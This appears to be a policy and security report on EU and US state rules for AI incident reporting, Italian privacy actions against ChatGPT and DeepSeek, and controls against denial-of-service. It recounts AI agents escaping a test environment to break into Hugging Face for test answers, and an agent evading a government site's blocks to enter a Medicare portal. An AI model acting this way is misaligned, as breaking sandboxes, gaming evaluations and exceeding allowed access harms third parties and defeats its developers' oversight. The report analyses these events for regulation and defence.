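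The judge also objected that sorting violations into finished and continuing ones would be impractical, because a court would have to examine the substance of the case before it knew which authority was allowed to bring it.

This reasoning is persuasive, partly because the Garante had already split one case between Rome and Dublin, and a one-stop shop is supposed to prevent that kind of confusion. The drawback is that a company can change regulators in the middle of an investigation. However, OpenAI had set up its Irish company six days before the first order, so it's hard to argue that it moved only to escape the fine. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* summarises, stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied. The judge decided the appeal on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds.

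The judgment does little to reduce the risk of another outage. OpenAI had challenged the fine, not the emergency order, and the judge noted that the GDPR still lets national authorities take provisional measures when they see an urgent need to protect people's rights. A company with an Irish office could therefore avoid an Italian fine and still temporarily lose its Italian users.

A company with no EU establishment can't use the one-stop shop. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI's American operator €158,000 over its privacy information, a late impact assessment and its protection of minors, according to Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). The Garante also faulted the company for being late to appoint an EU representative, which is a duty for companies without an EU establishment.

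### DeepSeek's reply

On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek for information about the personal data they collected. That same week, DeepSeek restricted new registrations, which it blamed on attacks. The companies replied on 30 January. According to the Garante's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they said they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient and blocked the service the same day.

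DeepSeek's argument resembles OpenAI's about launch day, and much the same answer applies. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services, even free services, to people inside it. A website merely being reachable from Italy wouldn't be enough by itself for the GDPR to apply, and DeepSeek could say that it never targeted Italy in particular. But letting people in Italy open accounts and chat goes further than having a reachable website. DeepSeek could also have made its argument while answering the questions, as OpenAI did.

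The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) calls the limitation on DeepSeek "definitive", whereas the ChatGPT order was temporary. The DeepSeek limitation has no end date, although the Garante opened an investigation and reserved the right to decide differently later. After the Rome judgment of March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as continuing.

ChatGPT was available in Italy again after four weeks, while DeepSeek was still banned more than a year later. Cooperation probably explains much of the difference, because a regulator can't set conditions for a company that denies being subject to the law. European worries about data going to China may also have contributed.

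Other governments have also restricted DeepSeek. In February 2025, Australia told its government agencies to remove it from their devices. South Korea's privacy regulator had the company pause new downloads that month, and they resumed in April. The US Department of Homeland Security issued a directive restricting federal use of DeepSeek on 19 October 2026. Kitson (2026), in *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*, reports that the directive applies to all government hardware and covers both DeepSeek's own tools and third-party applications built on its technology. dpa-AFX's *US Bans DeepSeek AI From Civilian Government Systems Over Security Concerns* (2026) says it applies only to most civilian federal systems. The narrower description is more likely to be right, because the department's cybersecurity directives generally bind only civilian agencies.

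### What happens to customers who built on the service

Businesses in Italy whose staff used ChatGPT lost access to it in 2023, like everyone else there. It's less clear that businesses using OpenAI's models through the API lost access too. The March order named only ChatGPT, and the Observatory's account mentions only ChatGPT services. But in April the Garante asked for a privacy notice covering the service in all its forms, including the API, so it could easily have written a broader order. The US government's order on Fable 5 did affect API customers.

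If the shop is in Italy and a regulator blocks the model its chatbot runs on, the shop has broken no rule but can't meet the conditions for lifting the block, because only the provider can rewrite its privacy notice or document its legal basis. The shop's contract may not help either if the provider isn't liable for outages caused by government orders. The shop can prepare by testing a second model and asking its provider for the dated assessment that OpenAI didn't have.

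The second model has to be legally as well as technically independent of the first. Most large language models were trained on text collected from the web, so a ruling that legitimate interest is not a legal basis for this could affect several providers at once, even if they share no servers.

Running an open model on its own machines would protect the shop from some orders. Italy's DeepSeek order is addressed to two companies and covers their service, so it doesn't obviously reach a shop that has downloaded the model and sends no data to China. The shop would then have to meet the data protection duties itself. But the American directive, as Kitson describes it, would remove the shop's chatbot from a federal agency's computers wherever the model ran.

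## Security and incident-reporting duties in the EU AI Act and US state laws

The Garante could act against ChatGPT and DeepSeek because both services handle personal data. The EU's AI Act and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate AI models and systems directly. They require some companies to secure their models and report serious incidents, so a company can break the law through a security failure even if no personal data leaks. But the incidents these laws describe are mostly deaths, injuries and disasters. The three state laws don't require a provider to report a chatbot outage, even one that lasts a month.

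### Which AI Act duties apply now

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system is *high-risk* if it is used for one of the purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The shop's support chatbot isn't high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and backup plans are one way to meet this requirement. They must also resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. The article lists data poisoning, tampered components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality, but not denial of service. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve an intended purpose,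 and a hiring tool that nobody can reach does not do this. Article 15 therefore probably covers a flood of requests that take a lot of computing power, though it sets no uptime figure.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, reduce systemic risks, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty to protect infrastructure could cover an attack that takes a data centre offline, but the preamble's discussion of this duty is mostly about leaks, theft and unauthorised access.

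Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

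| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, security and incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15, resilience and cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, use and monitoring | Businesses that use high-risk systems | The same dates |
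| Article 73, incident reports | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, probably the same dates |

Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with Article 55. The entry in the last row of the table is only probable because Article 73 is in a different chapter from the other high-risk rules, so it is not clear that their postponement covers it. However, Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so companies have little to report under it until the rules that define those systems take effect.

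The amendment tightened some rules, and Mondaq warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment expands the AI Office's enforcement role. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

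The maximum fine for breaching Articles 15, 26 or 55 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that for small companies the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Article 73 isn't on the list of duties that carry this fine, so the penalty for a late report on a high-risk system seems to depend on national law.

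### Three state laws and their clocks

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover a much smaller group of companies. A *frontier developer* is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A *large* frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million and must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

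| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Incident report due within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that one has occurred | Learning enough for a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
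| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's starting point in the table comes from the governor's signing memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident, as Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* states. An analysis for the California State Assembly incorrectly counts them from the incident itself. California and Illinois also set a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

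The event that starts a reporting period can affect the deadline more than the length of the period does. For example, a developer might see strong signs of an incident on 1 March and finish its investigation on 22 March. In Illinois, the report would be due on 4 March. If New York's period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, the report would be due there on 25 March. That is later than California's deadline if the incident counts as discovered on 1 March.

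The reporting duty also covers more developers than the penalty does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that frontier developers must report incidents in New York whatever their revenue, and the same is true in California and Illinois. But according to the law firm O'Melveny, California's fines apply to large frontier developers, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same limit. A smaller developer in either state could miss the reporting deadline without risking that fine.

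Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that neither California nor New York has an equivalent to the Illinois audit. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

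The audit covers only the Illinois law's section on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in the next section. The auditor will still see some evidence of incident handling, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer has to follow it. But an auditor could complete the required report without checking whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline for reporting any incident.

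### What counts as an incident

The state laws call a reportable event a *critical safety incident*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that all three define it identically. It has to be one of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a *catastrophic risk* that has come true
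- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The catastrophic risks are events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Stealing a model's weights without hurting anyone is therefore not a critical safety incident.

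In July 2026, during an internal evaluation of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the first three types in the definition clearly don't apply and that the fourth is doubtful. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or used every available method without hiding anything, and the losses from the break-in were limited, far short of a catastrophe.

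An official from California's Office of Emergency Services likewise said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed its role anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has since asked the state to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This change would cover the Hugging Face hack but still not an outage.

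A high threshold has some justification, because every report takes time from people who may be dealing with the incident, and an agency that receives hundreds of minor reports may miss a serious one. But the reports are short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a light duty could cover many more events, and that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until someone has investigated. Their second point is right, since a law meant to reveal unknown risks shouldn't require the developer to understand a risk before reporting it.

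### Outages, bills and missed disclosures

The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An outage qualifies only if it leads to one of these outcomes.

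| Event | EU AI Act | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's chatbot is down for a week | Not a serious incident | Not an incident |
| A system that prioritises emergency calls is down for an hour, and a caller dies as a result | A serious incident | Very unlikely to count, unless the developer had lost control of a frontier model |
| A thief spends $1.7 million through a stolen API key | Probably not, though "serious harm to property" leaves room for argument | Not an incident |
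| A large developer never publishes its safety framework | Not an incident, though the EU has its own documentation duties | Not an incident, but a breach that carries a fine |

The second row shows that the length of an outage matters less than what people were relying on. The word "irreversible" also excludes most infrastructure failures, because a power company that loses its control software for a day and then recovers has suffered a serious but perhaps not irreversible disruption.

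A denial-of-wallet attack would have to be enormous to count under the state laws. Even at $1.728 million a day, the most a thief could spend with a stolen key from OpenAI's highest usage tier, passing $1 billion would take:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,728,000 ≈ 579 days

Even then, a person would be responsible for the theft, and the law covers only acts on the list that the model itself committed. An agent that stole keys and ran up bills on its own could qualify, but only after losses large enough for any company to notice.

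A company that misses a required disclosure breaks the law even if no incident has occurred. The Illinois law fines large developers that don't publish a required document, don't report an incident, make misleading statements about their framework or don't follow it. Breaches of these duties are the closest match to the Cloud Security Alliance's "loss of governance/compliance", and outsiders can check for some of them on the company's website. It is harder to judge whether a company follows its own framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 with the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was complying, and the state's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported.

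The state laws cover availability only in a disaster. The Illinois framework must describe cybersecurity measures, but these protect unreleased model weights from tampering and transfer. The AI Act covers availability through Article 15's resilience duty, which has been postponed, and also covers outages that cause serious harm.

The NIS2 Directive, a general EU cybersecurity law, comes much closer to covering outages and financial losses. It defines an incident as an event that compromises availability, confidentiality, integrity or authenticity, and it requires an early warning within 24 hours if the incident is significant. For cloud computing providers, detailed rules from 2024 treat an incident as significant if it causes a complete outage of more than 30 minutes or a financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower. A three-hour outage and a $1.7 million bill would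 both exceed these thresholds. The rules show that a legislature can define a reportable outage precisely. However, it isn't settled whether a company that sells access to a model through an API counts as a cloud computing provider, and a small company would probably be exempt because of its size.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research team asked an agent to look up public spending on medicine. When an Australian government website blocked its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026). It got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June because it uses eastern Australian time.

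| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and reads public and non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
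| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The agent did little damage. It read parts of program files and settings, and wrote a test file to the server. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, as saying that the data was aggregated statistics and that no medical records were involved. The government complained mainly about the delay and how OpenAI disclosed the breach.

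If 12 August counts as the day OpenAI knew, and each law had covered the breach, these would have been the deadlines:

| Law | Deadline | Would the law have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 27 August | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around Australia's controls, not OpenAI's |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 15 August | Probably not, for the same reason, and neither was in force |
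| AI Act, Article 73 | 27 August at the latest | No, because a research agent like this one isn't a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No fixed date, or 17 August under the EU's code of practice | Possibly, if it had happened in the EU |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed the California deadline by 14 days and the New York and Illinois deadlines by 26. The voluntary code of practice in the last row, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI could argue that reading a few program files wasn't serious. It could also argue that the Act doesn't apply to this model, because the preamble excludes some models that a company uses only internally.

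All of these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so none would have started in the first weeks after the breach. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (quoted in Information Age). A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with those 54 days, but a duty to monitor agents while they run might have, which is a good reason to take OpenAI's proposal to California seriously.

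The reports would also have gone to US state agencies under the state laws and to European agencies under the AI Act, not to Australia. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to warn the organisation its model has broken into. A regulator could pass the information on, and Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the EU exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement. But Services Australia needed to fix its server, and a direct warning in August would have helped it more than a report to a European regulator.

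Some of the delay was on the Australian side. Albanese objected that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox, but the agency had set up that address to receive security tip-offs. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m., and nobody noticed it until the next day's routine check, almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI should still have phoned someone senior, since its own agent had broken into a government system. An organisation that publishes a security address should also have someone check it more than once a day, because otherwise half of a 72-hour warning period can pass before anyone reads the email.

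### Who has to act, the provider or the business

Under the AI Act, a *deployer* is a business that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign someone competent to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that notices a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

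A business can become a provider without training a model. Suppose the shop connects GPT-6 Astra to its recruitment software so that the model ranks job applicants. The shop has built a high-risk system and put it into service for its own use, so it would be the provider of that system, while OpenAI would remain the provider of the model. From December 2027:

- OpenAI has to secure the model, report serious incidents involving it to the AI Office, and give the shop documentation about what it can and can't do.
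- The shop has to meet Article 15 for the recruitment system, which includes making it resilient to faults, and report serious incidents under Article 73.

If OpenAI's service then fails for three days, the shop must be able to show what it had done to prepare, such as testing a second model or planning for staff to read the applications. OpenAI's compliance with Article 55 would not show that the shop had prepared. If the shop had bought a finished recruitment product instead, the seller would have the Article 15 duty and the shop would have only the deployer's duties.

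The state laws put all their duties on the company that trained the model. A shop that uses the model has nothing to file, but it also has no right to be told about an incident. Illinois exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests, and its agency doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2029. The shop won't be able to tell from that summary whether its own provider was involved.

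The shop therefore has to get its warnings by contract. It could ask its provider to report, within 72 hours, any security incident or long outage that affects the shop, with a named contact on each side. For its recruitment system, it should ask for 24 hours, because the shop may have to report the incident itself and the Article 73 deadline runs from the day the shop becomes aware of it. A large provider may refuse to change its standard terms for a small customer. If so, the shop can still subscribe to the provider's status page and decide in advance who reads the alerts at night.

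## Controls for availability and compliance in the AI Controls Matrix

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be resilient, but it leaves most of the engineering to the company. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) gives the company a more concrete list to work through. It is a free spreadsheet, released in July, with 243 controls in 18 domains, such as identity management, logging and business continuity. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 controls in the 2026 update.

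The matrix extends the alliance's older catalogue for cloud services, so a security manager who has never run a language model would recognise much of it. It covers door locks and staff screening as well as AI, which has its own Model Security domain of 13 controls. It explains in detail how a company should organise its security but is much less specific about tokens and GPU memory, so a company that wants to keep a chatbot running has to supply most of that detail itself.

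### How the matrix sorts its controls

As the Cloud Security Alliance explains, each control has five kinds of label:

- its type (specific to AI, specific to the cloud, or both)
- its owner
- the layer of the system it applies to, from the physical machines to the data
- the stage of the service's life, from preparation to retirement
- the threat categories it addresses.

The owner label is the most useful for dividing the work. When the shop builds its chatbot on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI is the *model provider* and the shop is the *application provider*. If the shop bought a finished chatbot instead, it would be an *AI customer*. The other two roles are the cloud company that supplies the machines and the *orchestrated service provider*, which runs a platform between the model and the application. The alliance publishes separate advice for each role, such as the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines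 for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), because one control can require different work from each. To plan capacity, for example, OpenAI buys GPUs, while the shop asks for a higher quota before its Christmas sale.

The Cloud Security Alliance didn't say how many controls carry the Denial of Service tag or the Loss of Governance/Compliance tag when it announced the two versions. A company can count them by filtering the spreadsheet, but the totals would be a poor measure of how well the matrix covers either threat. A general duty, such as reviewing security policies every year, is relevant to almost any threat, so it could count toward the Denial of Service total even though it doesn't directly stop a service from running out of GPU memory.

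Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links NIST's control for denial-of-service protection to only two of the matrix's 243 controls: I&S-02, Capacity and Resource Planning, and I&S-09, Network Defense. Bregkou says the matrix took its infrastructure controls from the cloud catalogue essentially unchanged. In that catalogue, the first control requires a company to plan and monitor its capacity so that performance meets the needs of the business. The second requires it to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on its network. Neither mentions tokens, the length of answers or spending.

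Another catalogue, the Secure Controls Framework, is more specific. Its *Resource Exhaustion & DoS Resilience* control calls for quotas, workload controls and the automatic suspension of runaway AI agents, which is enough detail for an engineer to start work. However, the framework has 1,534 controls, about six times as many as the matrix, so the relevant one is harder to find.

For compliance, the most specific controls are GRC-07 (Information System Regulatory Mapping), which requires a list of applicable rules, and A&A-04 (Requirements Compliance), which checks the company against them.

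### Ten short answers and ten long ones

Suppose two visitors each send the shop's chatbot ten requests a minute, the most it allows. One gets answers of 300 tokens, and the other has found a way to get 20,000:

10 × 300 = 3,000 tokens a minute

10 × 20,000 = 200,000 tokens a minute

A limit on requests applies equally to these two visitors, although one uses 67 times as many tokens as the other. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, the lighter user costs the shop 15 cents a minute and the heavier user costs it $10 a minute.

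If the shop runs Qwen3-8B on its own L40S card, the second visitor also crowds out everyone else. On a full card, each token takes about 50 milliseconds, so a 300-token answer takes 15 seconds and a 20,000-token answer takes nearly 17 minutes. The first visitor has two or three answers in progress at any time. The second would build up to:

10 per minute × 16.7 minutes = 167 answers

On average those answers would be half finished, and together they would need about 246 GB of KV cache. The card has 26.8 GB, so it would fill up long before then.

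A *token budget* limits the tokens that each visitor can use in a given time. With a budget of 10,000 tokens a minute, the first visitor uses less than a third of it, so the limit doesn't affect them. The second can get only one long answer every two minutes, which reduces the cost from $10 a minute to 50 cents.

The difficulty is that nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. The shop has to decide when to count the tokens:

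| When the shop counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| After the answer ends | A visitor starts ten long answers at once and uses 20 minutes' worth of budget before the shop has counted any of it |
| Before the answer starts, at the maximum length | With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, a visitor can have only two answers in progress, even if each needs just 300 |
| As the model writes | The budget can run out in the middle of a sentence |

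The best option is the last method combined with a limit on how many answers one visitor can have in progress. The shop can also let unused budget build up, for example to 40,000 tokens, so a visitor who occasionally needs a 20,000-token answer gets it without waiting. An attacker can use the same allowance, but only once every few minutes.

A token budget is hardest on legitimate users with unusual needs. A customer who wants a whole manual translated will hit the limit, and so may someone whose complicated complaint makes a reasoning model use many tokens before it answers. People who write in languages that the model splits into more tokens get less text for the same budget. If the shop counts tokens by internet address, people who share an address also share a budget. Twenty colleagues in an office, each using 3,000 tokens a minute, would need six times the budget of a single visitor.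 Counting by account avoids this but requires visitors to sign in.

The budget also doesn't limit the daily bill by much. A visitor who used all of it around the clock would cost:

10,000 × 1,440 × $0.00005 = $720 a day

The shop therefore still needs a daily limit for each visitor. It should keep the request limit too, because a flood of tiny requests can overload a web server while using very few tokens. If the request count resets at the start of every minute, however, a visitor can send ten requests just before the reset and ten more just after, all within a couple of seconds. Counting requests over the previous 60 seconds prevents this.

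### Sharing a crowded GPU

An *output cap* stops any answer that reaches a fixed length. It's the simplest control on the list and probably the most effective for its cost, but any cap low enough to help will cut off some genuine answers. If 99% of the shop's 10,000 daily answers are shorter than 1,000 tokens, a cap at that length will leave about 100 answers a day incomplete. The shop could give customers a button to continue, or set separate caps for parcel tracking and complaints.

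Caps don't stop an attacker from sending many requests at once. *Fair queuing* limits the effect on other customers by giving each customer a separate queue and next serving whoever has used the fewest tokens recently. Suppose one account has 40 requests waiting and ten other customers have one each. If the server takes turns between accounts, each of the ten waits behind at most one or two of the 40, rather than potentially all of them as in order of arrival. When the server has spare capacity, fair queuing delays nobody, including the heaviest user.

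Fair queuing divides turns among accounts rather than people, so an attacker can get more turns by opening more accounts. If ten customers have one account each and an attacker opens 90, the attacker gets 90% of the turns. Fair queuing also controls only which request starts next, so an answer already in progress keeps its memory until it ends or the server evicts it.

*Memory-aware admission* checks whether a request will fit in the KV cache before starting it. The 26.8 GB on the shop's card holds about 181,700 tokens. If the server reserves room for a 4,000-token maximum, it can run 45 requests at once and won't run out of memory. But if each request uses only 500 tokens, the card could hold about 360, so seven-eighths of the capacity is wasted. Reserving a typical amount and keeping some memory free for longer answers is a better compromise, but an attacker who sends only long requests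 can use up that margin.

The server also needs a rule for when the next request in line is too big to fit in memory. By default, vLLM makes every request behind it wait, which contributed to the 98-second delays in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Letting smaller requests go first would shorten the wait for most people, but the large request might never start while small ones kept arriving. A time limit solves this. After, say, 30 seconds, the server stops letting other requests go ahead of the large one and reserves memory for it as earlier requests finish.

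There is little evidence on how well these measures work together against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that most published remedies for overlong answers aim to make ordinary use more efficient and only a few address deliberate abuse. One of these few, PD3F, combines request scheduling with a change that makes the model more likely to end its answer, which presumably shortens some legitimate answers too. Another, RecurrentDetector, detects repeating patterns inside the model and stops the loop.

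Zhang and colleagues conclude that such measures are effective against denial-of-service attacks on text models. That seems too optimistic, because one of the servers in the *ThinkTrap* study collapsed while running software that looked for repeated text. An attacker can get a long answer that doesn't repeat itself, which this software wouldn't catch. The studies also use different measures of success, so a company can't compare two defences by their published results and would have to test both on its own traffic.

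### Keys, bills and runaway agents

Every per-user limit depends on *authentication*, which establishes who is sending a request. The matrix covers it with controls such as IAM-14, Strong Authentication, and IAM-15, Passwords and Secrets Management. Strong authentication makes it harder to log in as someone else, but a program usually identifies itself with a key, and anyone who copies the key can use it. Keys that expire after an hour limit the damage, but the chatbot then goes offline if the system that issues new keys breaks down.

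A *spending cap* works even when the thief has a valid key, provided that the provider counts usage quickly. A thief could spend $1,200 a minute on a top-tier OpenAI account, so a 15-minute delay in the usage figures would let the bill run $18,000 past the cap. Some products use "limit" for a setting that only sends an email. The shop should set a cap of a few dollars on a test account and check whether requests stop when spending reaches it.

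Agents need a limit for each task, because an agent can run up a bill in the middle of the night without anyone sending another request. A *circuit breaker* stops the agent when it reaches a set number of steps, tool calls or dollars. For the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each step, the input cost after *n* steps is:

**$0.01 × n × (n + 1)**

A $5 breaker would therefore stop it at step 22. That catches a loop early, but it would also stop a legitimate 50-step task less than halfway through, after the task has cost $5 and possibly produced nothing useful. It might also leave an action incomplete, such as a refund that the agent has paid out but not recorded. Pausing the agent to ask a person is usually better, as long as the questions aren't so frequent that the person stops reading them.

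A breaker that limits each agent's spending separately can fail when agents delegate work. With a $5 limit per agent, a task that grows into 121 agent runs can cost up to $605. The limit has to cover the whole task, including every agent it starts. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers have barely explored defences for agents, so companies largely have to develop their own.

### False alarms and spare capacity

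*Anomaly detection* looks for usage that differs from the normal pattern. It can catch things that fixed limits miss, such as a key that suddenly works at night from another country, but hostile requests are usually so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose 20 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests are hostile, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others:

18 real alarms + 100 false alarms = 118 alarms

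Only 15% of the alarms are real, so blocking automatically would turn away 100 customers to stop 18 requests. Existing detectors can do much worse. In the *FragToken* tests, they flagged 22% of an unaltered model's responses, which would be 2,200 a day here. The shop could instead respond to an alarm by reducing the account's token budget for an hour, so that an innocent customer would get slower service rather than none.

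RAND, a US research institute, also publishes tables of AI security controls and the threats they address. For models that a company builds into its internal products, it lists six controls against OWASP's old category of model denial of service, including two forms of anomaly detection. Its table for external products omits both and lists regular monitoring and audits, request limits, dynamic resource management and network protection. The omission is surprising because a public service has more unknown users. RAND doesn't give a reason, but public traffic may be so varied that detectors would raise too many alarms.

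*Failover* moves users to another server or provider when the first one fails. The matrix has several controls for this, including BCR-11 (Equipment Redundancy) and BCR-06 (Business Continuity Exercises). Failover fails most often because the remaining servers lack spare capacity. If a service runs on two servers, each 70% busy, and one breaks, the other receives 140% of the load it can handle and fails too. To prevent this, each server can be no more than 50% busy, which means paying for twice the hardware the service normally needs. With four servers, each can be up to 75% busy.

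Retries make a shortage of server capacity worse. If every customer's program retries three times after an error, an overloaded server may receive four times the normal number of requests when it can handle the fewest. Programs should wait longer after each failed attempt and eventually stop retrying.

Switching to a second provider avoids buying GPUs, but a barely used account may have a low quota. The shop might discover during an outage that its backup can handle only a tenth of its traffic. The shop also needs a plan for hostile requests, because failover will send them to the second provider along with the legitimate ones and may overload it as well.

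### The compliance controls

Most of the compliance work consists of keeping records and making sure that somebody acts on them:

| Task | Controls in the matrix | What the shop would keep | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | DCS-06, DSP-03 | A list of its AI systems, the model and supplier behind each, and the data they use | Staff start using a new tool without telling anyone |
| Responsibility | GRC-06 | A named person and a deputy for each duty | The person leaves |
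| Legal review | GRC-07, GRC-10 | A dated assessment of each system | The product changes afterwards |
| Logging | LOG-07, LOG-08 | Who used which model, when, and how many tokens | The logs contain personal data that the shop should have deleted |
| Supplier contracts | The STA domain | Notice periods, uptime promises and audit rights | The supplier insists on its standard terms |
| Incident reporting | SEF-07, SEF-08 | A list of authorities, deadlines and phone numbers | Nobody notices that the deadline has started to run |
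| Audit | A&A-02 | The findings and the date of each repair | The auditor checks the documents but not the system |

The inventory comes first because every other task depends on it. If the shop's recruiters sign up for a tool that ranks applicants and don't tell anyone, the shop may be using a high-risk system under the AI Act with no one assigned to oversee it. A yearly questionnaire would find such a tool months late. Checking company card payments to AI suppliers once a month would find it sooner and take about an hour.

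Timing matters as much in a *legal review*. OpenAI's lawyers began documenting the legal basis for training six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the Garante counted the delay against the company. The review should happen before launch and again when something important changes. For the shop, this could be a new model, a new country or a new use of the transcripts.

*Logging* is the one task where compliance duties can conflict with each other and with security. From December 2027, a business that uses a high-risk recruitment system will have to keep its logs for at least six months. Data protection law limits how long the shop can keep personal data, which is covered by DSP-16 (Data Retention and Deletion). Investigators also need the text of the prompts to work out why a thief used a stolen key. The shop can store usage records separately from the prompt text and delete the text sooner.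 But deleting it after 30 days may be too soon. If a thief starts on the first of the month and the bill arrives on the fifth of the next, the earliest prompts are already gone.

*Supplier contracts* are useful for getting information and some money back, but they don't keep a service running. If the shop pays its provider $2,000 a month and the contract refunds 10% of that after a bad outage, the shop gets $200. It could easily owe more than that to the retailers who use its chatbot.

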